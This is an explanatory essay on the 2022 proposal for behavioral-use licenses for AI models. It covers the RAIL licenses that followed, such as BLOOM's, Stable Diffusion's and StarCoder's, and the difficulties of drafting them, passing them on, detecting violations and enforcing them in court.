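# "Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI" (2022): The Proposal, the Licenses That Followed and the Objections

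## What the paper proposed and why

A behavioral-use license is a license for software, data or an AI model that forbids or requires certain uses of the material. For example, a developer might let anyone download and modify a face-recognition model on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance. A term like this is called a behavioral-use clause. Ordinary open-source licenses cover copying, modification and credit, but let people use the material for any purpose.

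In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued that AI developers should routinely release their work under licenses that restrict how it can be used. They thought that ethics guidelines had no force and that legislation came too slowly. They proposed licensing as an addition to both and did not expect it to replace either. They posted a first version of the paper online in November 2020 and presented a later version in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

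### The authors and the RAIL initiative

Danish Contractor worked at IBM Research, Daniel McDuff at Microsoft Research, and Brent Hecht at both Microsoft and Northwestern University. Christopher Hines was a lawyer at K&L Gates. Julia Haines, a user experience researcher at Google, and Jenny Lee listed their affiliation as the Responsible AI Licenses initiative (RAIL), a volunteer group to which the other four also belonged. Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li joined as authors for the conference version.

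The RAIL Initiative is older than the paper. Its *From RAIL to Open RAIL* gives 2019 as the founding year, and several of the same people later dated the idea to 2018. That fits what the founders told VentureBeat at the launch. They said they had met in the Future of Computing Academy, a group that Hecht co-chaired within the Association for Computing Machinery, and that Hines had written the first two licenses, one for end users and one for source code, after most of a year of discussion. According to the Open Source Initiative's webinar summary *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, part of the inspiration was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' personal data.

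ScanCode LicenseDB, a public license database, has a copy of the source-code license, listed as the *Responsible AI Source Code License* and dated February 12, 2019. The sample license at the end of the paper repeats most of its wording but has a different list of forbidden uses. So the licenses came before the paper's reasoning for them. The RAIL Initiative calls the paper a "theoretical framework" for its licenses, which seems about right.

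The engineering association IEEE began work on a technical standard for responsible AI licensing in September 2019 and published it in November 2024, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024). In April 2023, AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, offered researchers with accepted papers a license of this kind for their code and trained models, according to its *RAIL License* (2023).

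### Sharing without control

Large computer science conferences expected researchers to submit code with their papers, and some journals required them to share data and code. Contractor and colleagues thought this was good for science because others could check a result, build on it, and enter the field without a large budget.

"Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI" raised the concern that AI methods had become general enough to serve harmful as well as useful purposes. Much the same model design, trained on different sets of images, can recognize a face, find a cancerous region in a mammogram, or pick out people and buildings from an unmanned vehicle. People can use systems that generate text, images and audio to slander others with deepfakes or mass-produce fake news. A developer may also want to keep a model out of settings where its mistakes would hurt someone, knowing that it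 learned from narrow data or that nobody has tested it properly for bias.

GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, made the problem more serious. Training it reportedly cost more than $10 million. Few organizations could afford to build an equivalent, so a great many people would want to use GPT-3 for tasks OpenAI had never planned.

In 2020, a developer worried about misuse could publish everything and give up control, or limit what it released. OpenAI had tried partial release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a much smaller version and withholding the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without its maker. With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI kept the model on hosted servers and let researchers send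 it requests, so it could cut off anyone who misused it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft went further with facial recognition and announced that they would stop offering general-purpose systems to the police.

All of these methods keep control by withholding something. A license promised to let developers release everything and still limit how it was used. This mattered most for small teams. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) later wrote in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that researchers who couldn't afford custom contracts often had to choose between releasing with no restrictions and not releasing at all.

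### Why guidelines and legislation seemed insufficient

Companies, universities and policy institutes had already written plenty of ethics guidelines. Contractor and colleagues cite a survey of 84 of them, in which between 73 and 86 percent included principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability. But compliance was voluntary, and they feared "ethics washing", a show of good principles with little behind it. Contractor had been blunter at the launch of RAIL, telling VentureBeat that guidelines were "fruitless" in the legal world. The survey supports their argument less than it seems to, because it recorded what the guidelines contained and did not measure whether the organizations that signed them behaved any differently.

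Legislation is binding, as in the paper's examples of the European Union's data protection regulation and San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition. But the paper argues that it moves too slowly, because lawmakers deliberate for a long time, often without experience of computer science, while the software keeps improving.

In 2024 McDuff and colleagues added a better reason, which would apply even if legislatures acted quickly. Whether a use is safe often depends on the particular model. A translation system with a high error rate is harmless to a tourist but could seriously harm a patient by garbling their medical records. The developer knows the error rate, whereas legislators have to write rules for broad categories. McDuff and colleagues concede in the same paper that government is better placed to handle a technology's effects in the long term, which makes licenses mainly a stopgap.

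The EU and California have since partly closed that gap with laws that require AI developers to disclose safety risks. But as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, these requirements apply mainly to models above a very high threshold of training computation. Developers of smaller open models still have room to set their own terms.

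Contractor and colleagues saw an advantage in letting developers decide which uses of their work are acceptable, since it spread the power to define responsible use beyond governments and large companies. They acknowledged as a drawback that anyone who rejects the terms cannot get the code or data. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) would rather have statutes separate good uses of AI from bad ones than leave it to "private fiat". They argue that private terms can also discourage honest research and shut out competitors.

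### What a license is

The proposal depends on intellectual property, the legal rights that include patents, trademarks and copyright. The most important here is copyright, which gives the author of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. Anyone else generally needs permission to do these things, and a license gives that permission, usually with terms attached.

In the paper's account a license needs at least four parts:

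- a licensor, the person or organization with exclusive legal rights over the material;
- a licensee, who receives the permission;
- a description of the intellectual property in question;
- the restrictions, which may concern territory, duration, royalties, sublicensing or behavior.

Open-source licenses fall into two broad groups, neither of which restricts what the software is used for. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets people use, change and sell the software with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a derivative, meaning something made from the licensed material, to pass on the same freedoms.

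A RAIL applies the copyleft mechanism to use restrictions. Anyone who passes on the material or a derivative must also pass on the restrictions, so they apply to downstream users who never dealt with the original developer. The RAIL Initiative makes this comparison to copyleft in its *FAQ*. In August 2022, the initiative named a permissive category of these licenses, OpenRAIL, which allows free access, modification, redistribution and commercial use as long as users pass on the restrictions.

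Contractor and colleagues see at least two legal claims against a licensee who breaks the terms. One is breach of contract, because the licensee broke a promise. Another is infringement, because the licensee did something that requires the rights holder's permission, such as copying the work, in a way the license did not allow.

American courts decide between contract and copyright claims by asking what sort of term the licensee broke. The leading case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned open-source software for model railroads. The trial court thought the alleged violations amounted only to breach of contract, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2008. As Stanford CIS (2008), a law school research center, summarized the ruling, the law offers contract remedies for breaking "mere covenants" and copyright remedies for breaking conditions of the license. The digital rights group EFF explained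 that a covenant is something the user agrees not to do, while a condition is something the user must satisfy to have a license at all.

A contract binds only the people who entered into it, but copyright can also be enforced against people who didn't, which matters a good deal when a model is passed on many times.

### The argument and its assumptions

Put together, the case for behavioral-use licensing runs as follows:

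1. AI developers hold legal rights in the code, models and data they make.
2. Rights holders can attach conditions to the permission they give.
3. Drafters can turn the statements in ethics guidelines into such conditions.
4. Licensors can enforce the conditions, or the prospect of enforcement will deter misuse.

The paper's definition of a licensor assumes that developers hold the necessary rights. Its only qualification is that nobody can license more than they have the power to grant. The assumption is safe for source code, since US courts have treated code as copyrightable for decades.

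The case for copyright in model weights is much weaker. Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright probably does not cover them, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process produces the weights. Even if a court found enough human authorship, weights function as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, which copyright does not protect. Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent in 2026, though they also thought protection unlikely. By 2024, McDuff and colleagues, including Contractor, themselves described the application of copyright to AI as uncertain.

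The paper does discuss a different problem for data, where the people who produce it often can no longer choose its license. Wikipedia's text, which is widely used to train AI, carries a Creative Commons license that individual contributors cannot change.

So the assumption holds best for source code, which one of the two original RAIL licenses covers. Developers have since applied behavioral-use clauses mainly to models, for which the assumption is weakest.

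"Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI" makes a good case that a rights holder can attach conditions to a license. Software companies already limit customers to internal use, forbid them to modify code, or confine a product to certain countries, and Creative Commons licenses require attribution. Behavioral clauses would extend this practice. However, Henderson and Lemley note that a copyright suit can enforce only limits that connect directly to the copyright grant. The GPL's central requirement concerns distribution, which copyright plainly governs. Because a ban on deceiving people with a model concerns what someone does after obtaining a copy, a court could well treat it as a covenant, which would leave the licensor with only a contract claim.

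"Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI" demonstrates how to turn guidelines into license conditions by drafting clauses from statements in an ethics declaration and facts in IBM's published documentation of five AI models. The authors say the clauses illustrate what could exist, and they don't argue for these particular ones. The exercise shows that someone can write such clauses, but it cannot show that a judge, or a user trying to comply, would know how to apply them.

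The proposal depends most on its claim about enforcement and deterrence, which has the least evidence behind it. "Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI" lists courts, arbitration and, for hosted services, cutting off access as means of enforcement, but acknowledges that a volunteer developer would struggle to sue a large corporation. Hines told VentureBeat in 2019 to expect "several legal challenges".

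"Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI" also argues that license terms can deter misuse. Large organizations have lawyers review the license of any software before they adopt it, and already prefer some open-source licenses to others. A company that finds a use forbidden in the terms will probably avoid that use rather than risk a lawsuit. This is plausible, and it could work even if nobody ever sued. But it applies to organizations with legal departments. A person who downloads an image model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate goes through no such review.

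Contractor and colleagues also argue that a license signals to other developers and to governments that its author takes responsibility for the technology. This argument does not depend on copyright. They hoped that enough of these signals would build a norm. They might, but a signal without enforcement is close to being another ethics guideline, and Contractor and colleagues concede that unenforced licenses could make ethics washing worse.

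The paper's two main examples, which it calls case studies, are drafting exercises. It reports no experiment or survey comparing what people do with restricted and unrestricted models. Five years after the paper's first version, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), which Contractor also co-wrote, still listed the effectiveness of these licenses as a subject for further research and noted that the clauses had not been tested in court.

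## Writing the restrictions

Contractor and colleagues could write a much more precise clause when they started from a known weakness in one of IBM's models than when they started from a principle in an ethics declaration. But the licenses that developers later adopted mostly seem to have started from principles.

### Turning a principle into a clause

The ethics declaration was the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of principles for responsible AI. Under one of its principles, nobody should develop AI systems "to spread untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda", and developers should design them to contain the spread of such material. In the clause that Contractor and colleagues based on this principle, the licensee promises not to use the technology to enable the distribution of any of the three. A licensee who discovers that this is happening by accident must take countermeasures,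 "including human agents", to prevent or limit it.

The clause places the duty on the user instead of the developer, as a license must. It also turns a loose aim about design into a duty to act after discovering a problem, which is an improvement because a court could find out when a company learned of the problem and what it did next. But the clause repeats the Declaration's key words without defining them. "Untrustworthy information" might cover a rumor, a horoscope or an early scientific result that turns out to be wrong, and few people who distribute propaganda would call it untrustworthy.

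The paper itself contains a good argument against this kind of drafting. The license for JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues observe that most users could convince themselves that they aren't doing evil. Most could also convince themselves that they aren't spreading propaganda.

Another example clause leaves out part of its source. The Declaration opposes imitating a person's voice or appearance to damage their reputation or to manipulate other people, but the clause mentions only reputation. Someone who clones a man's voice to trick his mother into sending money is manipulating her, but may not harm his reputation. A separate clause against causing confusion between AI systems and humans would probably cover this case.

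### Turning a known weakness into a clause

Contractor and colleagues found the weaknesses in FactSheets, the documents in which IBM records a model's purpose, performance, known biases and poor operating conditions.

IBM trained its weather forecaster on data from the northeastern United States, and the FactSheet reports very poor predictions elsewhere. The matching clause forbids using the model to forecast weather outside that region. This restriction follows directly from the documented weakness, and a forecast for Texas would clearly break it. Only the region's border is vague, and a list of states would fix that. The ban may be too broad, though. Contractor and colleagues worried most about uses that put lives at risk, such as storm alerts, but their clause would also stop a student from testing the model on Texas weather. It makes no exception for someone who retrains the model on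 Texan data, which would remove the reason for the ban.

The object detector recognizes 80 kinds of object. According to its FactSheet, it does badly with noisy images, low resolution and poor lighting, and IBM had tested it for gender bias but for no other kind. The clause for this model forbids any use "in the context of law enforcement, security, or surveillance", which is a big step from those limitations. Poor lighting is a reason for any user not to run the detector on dim footage. Under this clause, an airport could not use the model to spot abandoned suitcases in a bright hall, but a delivery company could use it to steer a robot at night. Just before the clause, the paper suggests restricting the model's use in autonomous agents, but the clause omits this restriction.

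The untested biases are a better reason to keep the police from using the model. But a ban on all security work depends mostly on a view about that work, and the FactSheet only partly supports the ban.

A clause can also require a precaution. IBM's sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, handles sarcasm badly, so the licensee must add human reviewers when using it on informal speech or unfiltered social media. This deals with the weakness and leaves the model usable. For an image captioning model, the paper proposes banning its use to identify things for visually impaired people, because a wrong description could endanger them. These people also have the most to gain from a captioning model, and a required warning might have served them better.

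### The sample license

The paper ends with a complete sample license, adapted from Apache 2.0. The sample license lets anyone copy the software, make derivatives and distribute both, worldwide and without royalties. It covers only copyright, whereas Apache 2.0 also licenses the contributors' patents.

The licensee agrees not to use the software or any derivative for three purposes drawn from the Montreal Declaration: spreading untrustworthy information, passing AI off as human, and imitating a person to damage their reputation. Developers can add more restrictions in a placeholder. The licensee also agrees to the restrictions on behalf of any third party under its control. Anyone who distributes any part of the software must include a complete copy of the license, so that each new recipient gets the same terms.

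If a forbidden use occurs, the licensor may:

- end the license, disable the software through built-in or later-installed instructions, and take possession of every copy without notice;
- demand the return of all copies, or their destruction with written proof;
- post a prominent notice of the violation on its website for a year;
- "release/delete" any data collected through the software;
- notify everyone affected.

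As printed, the sample notice reads "this License was violated by the Licensor", so a developer who published it would be naming itself as the violator instead of the user. Contractor and colleagues obviously meant the licensee, but anyone who copies the sample will repeat the error.

These remedies are badly matched to the restrictions, whether or not a developer could enforce them. Earlier in the paper, Contractor and colleagues advise licensors to consider different kinds of breach and give the licensee a way to fix each one, noting that a simple notice may be enough for an inadvertent breach. The sample license has no such step. A company that finds its chatbot repeating a false rumor and promptly assigns staff to stop it has arguably done what the clause requires, but the licensor could still claim that a forbidden use had occurred and shut the software down. The power to "release" data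 is also worrying, since the data may describe the people harmed by the misuse.

### The licenses that followed

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote the first widely known license of this kind for a large model, with help from the RAIL Initiative. The license covered BLOOM, a multilingual language model, and was dated May 19, 2022, a month before the FAccT conference. BigScience then adapted it into a general version for any model, dated August 18.

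Other developers soon reused the text. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* names the BLOOM license as the basis of CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion. BigCode, a related project, rewrote BigScience's general version for StarCoder, its code-writing model.

The links to the other main licenses are looser. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* describes the licenses that AAAI offered its authors as "similar to" BigScience's. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) wrote its own terms for the ImpACT licenses, and Meta wrote its own for Llama 2.

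| License | Relation to the BLOOM license | Forbidden uses | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience RAIL (BLOOM) | The original | 13, including medical advice, impersonation and undisclosed machine-generated text | Pass on the restrictions; make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | Adapted from it | 11 of BLOOM's 13, without impersonation and undisclosed machine-generated content | Same as BLOOM |
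| BigCode OpenRAIL-M (StarCoder) | Revised from BigScience's general version | 14, including malware | Pass on the same or equivalent restrictions; document any changes to the model |
| AI Pubs | Similar, from the same initiative | Include discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law | Separate versions for models and source code |
| ImpACT (AI2) | No documented descent | Include military weapons and military surveillance | Rights to share depend on assessed risk |
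| Llama 2 (Meta) | No documented descent | Include activities that risk death or injury, and hiding known dangers from end users | Extra licensing requirements above 700 million monthly users |

BigCode distinguishes licenses based on the BLOOM text from those that share only the aim of promoting responsible use, and puts Meta's license for the original LLaMA in the second group. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues measured shared wording by counting the pairs of consecutive words that licenses had in common. Most licenses overlapped by at least 10 percent with at least one other. But one of their examples of similarity is BigScience's ban on defaming or harassing others, next to Llama's ban on harassment, threats and bullying, and those two clauses share no pair of consecutive words. They show that both organizations worried about harassment, which people listing the harms of a language model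 will probably think of without copying anyone.

### How the wording changed

BLOOM's clause on false information is much narrower than the paper's. It forbids generating or spreading "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others", so a licensor would have to show both that the information was false and that the user meant harm. The drawback is that the clause allows propaganda that is true but misleading, and falsehoods that someone spreads carelessly.

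Other BLOOM clauses stayed very broad. One forbade generating text "in any context" without disclosing that a machine wrote it. In a BigScience discussion, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this would threaten the whole field of linguistic steganography. The field studies how to hide secret messages in ordinary-looking text, for instance to get past a censor, which fails if the text is labeled as machine-written. BigCode later limited its version of the clause to information in a "public context". This change helps with laboratory work but not with evading censors.

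CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) dropped that clause and the ban on impersonation, a strange omission for an image generator's license. The impersonation ban in BigScience's general license, published only four days earlier, explicitly mentions deepfakes. The Stable Diffusion model card lists impersonating people without their consent as misuse, but the license does not prohibit it. A victim's best hope would be one of the remaining clauses, such as the one against defamation and harassment.

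BigCode made the most careful revision. It narrowed BLOOM's ban on all medical advice to cover only advice meant to replace a professional's. It also replaced BLOOM's ban on generating information for use in law enforcement or asylum processes with a ban on fully automated decisions in those settings, and dropped the duty to try to use the latest version of the model.

Many of these changes make the license easier to follow, but one weakens it considerably. The BLOOM license forbade any use that was intended to discriminate or that had "the effect of" discriminating. BigCode kept only the ban on intended discrimination. A company that screens job applicants with a biased model, and never checks it, would violate the BLOOM license but probably not BigCode's. Such careless use is one of developers' main fears about AI, and a rule about intentions does little to prevent it.

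Commercial users influenced the revision. According to the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), BigCode tested some of the clauses against real commercial contracts because company lawyers struggled to match the restrictions with terms they already used. The revised license lets a company reword the restrictions as long as the new wording achieves the same purpose. In exchange, anyone who shares a modified model must document it at least as well as the original.

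BigCode acknowledges that restrictions can be too generic or too narrow, and that its list doesn't cover every harmful use. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, raises the more basic problem that a user reading the list can't tell which breaches the developer would really mind. A developer who picks such a license wants something between perfect obedience to the list and the complete freedom of the MIT license, but Mitchell asks, "where between, more precisely?"

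AI2 instead tied its terms to risk. According to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*, AI2 rates each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determines which license applies. AI2 lets people pass on low-risk material but limits the distribution of medium- and high-risk material to internal use. The *ImpACT License Low Risk* requires developers to tell AI2 what they intend a derivative for before they release it. No other license in the table gives the licensor this kind of information, which it would need to revise its restrictions sensibly.

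### What the names mean

By August 2022 the RAIL label covered licenses with different terms. People kept asking whether they could redistribute BLOOM, and according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, they could. But Meta had released models under research-only licenses that also counted as RAILs, so the initiative devised a naming scheme.

The letters after "RAIL" in a license's name show what its use restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application or service, M for a model and S for source code, always in that order. A RAIL-MS license restricts the use of both a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" marks a permissive license, which lets recipients put the material under a different license if they keep the use restrictions. BLOOM's license restricted only the model, and the model's source code remained under ordinary open-source terms.

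The name doesn't tell anyone which uses the license forbids. CreativeML and BigCode are both OpenRAIL-M licenses, and only one of them bans impersonation.

Even the initiative has had trouble applying the scheme. Its four AI Pubs licenses are an open and a research-only version for models, and the same two for source code. Yet it describes the whole set as designed for research use, and McDuff and colleagues describe the AI Pubs OpenRAIL as research-only. Under the scheme, a license limited to research should not have the "Open" prefix.

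### Attempts at standard wording

By 2024, McDuff and colleagues worried that the growing number of these licenses would confuse people. They collected 77 clauses from seven licenses: the AI Pubs, BigScience, Llama 2 and ImpACT licenses, an early version of the BigCode license, and the licenses for the Falcon language model and the GRID robotics platform. Two of them independently sorted the clauses by the use each restricted, and the team ended up with 22. Nearly all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, most covered privacy, and only some covered health care or the military.

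This is decent evidence that developers worry about similar harms, but weaker evidence that they agree on rules, because merging clauses can hide their differences. For example, the study's combined clause on medical advice makes exceptions for accredited systems and for supervision by medical professionals, while BLOOM's clause has no exceptions.

The same study includes half-hour interviews with four researchers and developers who had released language, code, vision or robotics projects under such licenses. They said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. One said that licensing was "not our expertise". A roboticist had needed a clause about physical destruction, which existing licenses lacked. Another interviewee had avoided altering an open-source license because outsiders would struggle to tell the variants apart. McDuff and colleagues interviewed nobody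 who had rejected a restrictive license or had to comply with one. The interviews explain why a developer might want help with drafting, but they can't show whether users understand the resulting license.

McDuff and colleagues concluded that developers needed "standardized customization", and the RAIL Initiative built a tool for it. The Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* explains that a developer chooses a type of license, selects what it covers and adds restrictions from a menu. Each license gets a unique identifier so that others can trace which restrictions apply. Ten clauses are mandatory and 15 are optional.

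In 2025 McDuff and colleagues analyzed 308 licenses that people had made with the generator over 14 months, leaving out obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. The most popular type allowed only research use. Users chose more restrictions for models than for source code, and they seldom chose clauses about activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues guess that users found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

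McDuff and colleagues also report that developers are converging on common sets of clauses. The generator's data is weak evidence of this, because every license it makes contains the same ten clauses. About half of the users customized the rest of the license. Users may also generate a license without releasing anything under it, although McDuff and colleagues name several projects that did release work this way, including vision models for use at sea and a system for autonomous driving.

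According to the AI Standards Hub, the scope of IEEE Standard 2840-2024 includes standard definitions, references to relevant laws, ways to identify violations, and considerations for particular fields. The standard does not require any specific clauses, so two licenses could both follow it and forbid quite different things.

A developer who adopts a standard list makes no use of what they know about their own model's faults, which was the best reason for letting developers write restrictions. The paper's weather clause works because its author knew exactly where one model failed. BigScience's general license is supposed to suit any model, so it can't include a clause that specific. The generator only partly solves this problem, because its menu consists of clauses from earlier licenses, and the RAIL Initiative advises people not to modify the restrictions in its sample licenses without a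 legal expert.

### Who should choose the clauses

In practice, whoever releases the model chooses the restrictions. BigCode justifies deciding what is appropriate by saying that creators should do what they can to prevent harm from their work. BLOOM's license came out of conversations among many BigScience participants. This was more democratic than leaving the choice to a company's legal department, but the participants were still mostly the people building the model.

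Contractor and colleagues wanted to involve the people who produce the data. Organizations already share datasets under agreements that specify the data, who may use it and for what purpose. Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, for example, requires users of its datasets to accept a research use agreement. Contractor and colleagues proposed adding behavioral-use clauses to such agreements so that later uses would reflect the data producers' values.

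Fixed licenses like Wikipedia's are not the only serious obstacle. Many people who use a search engine don't know that they are producing valuable data, and the company that runs it has no incentive to let them license it. A model's license may also be more permissive than the license of the data that went into it. As an ideal solution, the paper suggests letting interested contributors vote on the clauses or deliberate about them. It mentions Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub and workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as communities that might do so.

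This is an attractive idea, but the paper doesn't say who would count as a contributor, whether someone who wrote a thousand articles would get more votes than someone who fixed a comma, or what would happen to the data of contributors who lost the vote. A large model uses data from many communities, which may well vote for incompatible rules. The RAIL Initiative hasn't solved the simpler problem of drafting either. It left data out of the generator at launch because it was still working on suitable legal language.

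Contractor and colleagues also admit that their licenses give people no direct way to say "no", because refusing the terms means going without the code or data, and that the licenses may entrench existing power. They argue that explicit restrictions at least make the developer's judgment about proper use visible. This is true, but people who can see that judgment may still be unable to change it. A person whose face is scanned by a surveillance system is neither licensor nor licensee and has no part in the agreement.

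A licensee has slightly more recourse. The RAIL Initiative suggests that anyone whose harmless project falls under a restriction should ask the licensor for an exception. However, BLOOM's license identifies the licensor only as "the participants of BigScience".

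## Passing on, detecting and enforcing the restrictions

A behavioral-use clause does little good if the people who misuse a model never see it, or if nobody can detect the misuse. Contractor and colleagues tell licensors to ask how they can detect violations, what the consequences would be, and how they can enforce the license. The answers depend heavily on how the developer released the model.

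Suppose a developer working alone releases a text-generating model under an OpenRAIL license that forbids spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others. Someone fine-tunes the model and uploads the new version without the original terms. A third person downloads that version and uses it to write hundreds of posts claiming a local clinic gives children contaminated vaccines. This is a very clear violation, but the developer would still struggle to do anything about it.

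### Whether the terms travel with the model

The trouble starts with the person who removed the terms, and two large audits suggest that such people are common.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected license information for 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They then searched GitHub for Python files that named one of 9,112 well-liked models, and checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in nearly 140,000 projects. They compared each model's license with the licenses in the projects that used it, and found that 35.5 percent of the 362,424 pairings conflicted. In most of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific license, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive one.

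Jewitt and colleagues describe this as developers eliminating restrictive clauses, but in many cases the developers could have done nothing wrong. A program that uses a model often contains only the model's name and fetches the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. An MIT license on that program covers the program's own code and need not apply to the model. The audit compared licenses without checking whether each project distributed any weights. The result also depends on which rules define a conflict. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't account for AI-specific restrictions, only 3.2 percent of the pairings conflicted.

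The audit also did not measure harmful use, and whether a project includes the license terms doesn't show how it is used. The finding still matters because people who build on one of these projects will often find no mention of the restrictions in its files, so they may not know there are rules to follow.

Much of this is probably neglect. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied permissive licenses, which require little more than keeping the license text and copyright notice. They traced 124,278 chains, each from a dataset to a model to an application. In 28,724 of these chains, all three were labeled with an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD license. The researchers searched the files of the datasets, models and applications in those chains for the license text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

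Of the 4,077 models, 95.8 percent lacked the license text and only 3.2 percent had both the text and the notice, whereas 74.2 percent of the applications had both. Large organizations did no better than hobbyists. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face had both. Even when a model had both, applications that used it kept its notice in only 5.75 percent of cases.

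Jewitt and colleagues suspect the sites' design is partly responsible. GitHub projects conventionally keep the license in its own file, while Hugging Face encourages developers to pick a label for the model's page. One model, used by 907 applications in the audit, has an Apache 2.0 label but no license text, so the developers of those applications have no text to copy from it.

The 2026 audit left out RAILs, and their users may take more care because these licenses exist to impose restrictions. Still, people who don't keep a short notice that places no burden on them seem unlikely to pass on a page of prohibitions.

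A developer who does want to pass on the terms may find them unclear. BigScience's general license requires each recipient to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in any agreement that covers the model. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell, a lawyer, asks who is supposed to be able to enforce it: the original developer, the person who passed the model on, or the victim of the misuse. The license also says that users must "comply" with the restrictions but never quite says that they must agree to them, and lawyers look for agreement when they want a contract. Mitchell could not tell whether someone who passes on a model has to sue violators or only has to be able to.

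### Detecting a violation

The developer in the example would have to hear about the vaccine posts and then connect them to the model. Contractor and colleagues concede that some material is much harder to police than other material. A photographer can find a stolen photo online, but the maker of a spelling corrector can hardly tell which documents it corrected. The developer of a text generator faces the same problem, since its output looks like ordinary writing.

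"Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI" suggests that licensors require annual audits or regular reports of use. This could work for a company that knows its customers, but a developer who lets anyone download the weights has no list of users to audit. In *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, a reply to the paper from the month after the conference, Leigh Dodds (2022) objects that nobody can effectively monitor how others use a model or dataset.

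A company that keeps its model on its own servers can much more easily detect violations, because every request passes through those servers. OpenAI has caught foreign influence operations this way. But Henderson and Lemley point out that such monitoring can mean reading confidential material, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much monitoring they do.

By 2025 McDuff and Contractor, who helped write the 2022 paper, largely agreed with Dodds about the state of monitoring. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff and colleagues call monitoring tools "severely lacking". Code scanners can find projects that use RAIL-licensed code but are much worse at detecting how people use it. McDuff and colleagues suggest three remedies: fingerprints that let developers recognize copies of their models, watermarks that let software recognize a model's output, and public forums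 where people can report violations.

A watermark could connect the vaccine posts to the developer's model if it survived the fine-tuning. But the license forbids only posts that are both false and meant to harm, and a watermark could not show either. The clinic's staff would know that the posts were false long before the developer heard of them, so a well-run complaints forum might be more useful for this kind of misuse than either technical tool.

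McDuff and colleagues expect that if tracking stays this poor, some developers will try to enforce the restrictions by making models perform badly at forbidden tasks. This approach would also be fragile, as Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting just 3 percent of a model's weights removed its safeguards.

### What follows from a violation

If the developer does trace the posts, the obvious response is to end the poster's license. This has a real effect when the model is hosted. Henderson and Lemley report that in January 2024 OpenAI, which needed no court order, banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group that supported him.

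Contractor and colleagues recognize that cutting off access is easier than suing, and that this makes hosting a model appealing to anyone who cares about enforcement. This somewhat undercuts their proposal, which was meant to let developers release everything and still limit its use, because developers can cut off access only if they don't release the model.

Terminating a license does not stop the model weights from working for someone who already has them, and many interchangeable programs can run them. Someone who has ignored the restrictions will probably ignore the notice of termination too.

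Dodds also objects that most of the harm may already have happened by the time anyone discovers a breach, and that withdrawing permission does not repair it. Even if most legal remedies arrive late, a successful defamation suit would at least pay the clinic damages, which ending the license would not. The clinic could bring that suit against the poster whether or not the model had a license, and doing so is probably its better option.

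Dodds also notes that people may discover a new harmful use after a model's release. The developer can add a restriction to the license, but people who accepted the earlier version can keep using the model under the earlier terms.

Termination of the license is a much more serious threat to a company that has built a product on the model than to an anonymous poster, because the company could lose the right to sell that product.

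Under California's AI Transparency Act, providers must contractually require licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Ordinary RAILs put no such duty on the licensor. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a provider could enforce even the California term in court.

### Enforcing the terms in court

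If the poster carries on, the developer's remaining option is to sue. Henderson and Lemley think such a suit would run into problems at each stage under US law.

A developer could sue whoever posted the weights for copyright infringement even without a contract, but copyright probably doesn't protect weights. The developer might compare them to object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which courts protect even though humans can't read it either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody writes the weights.

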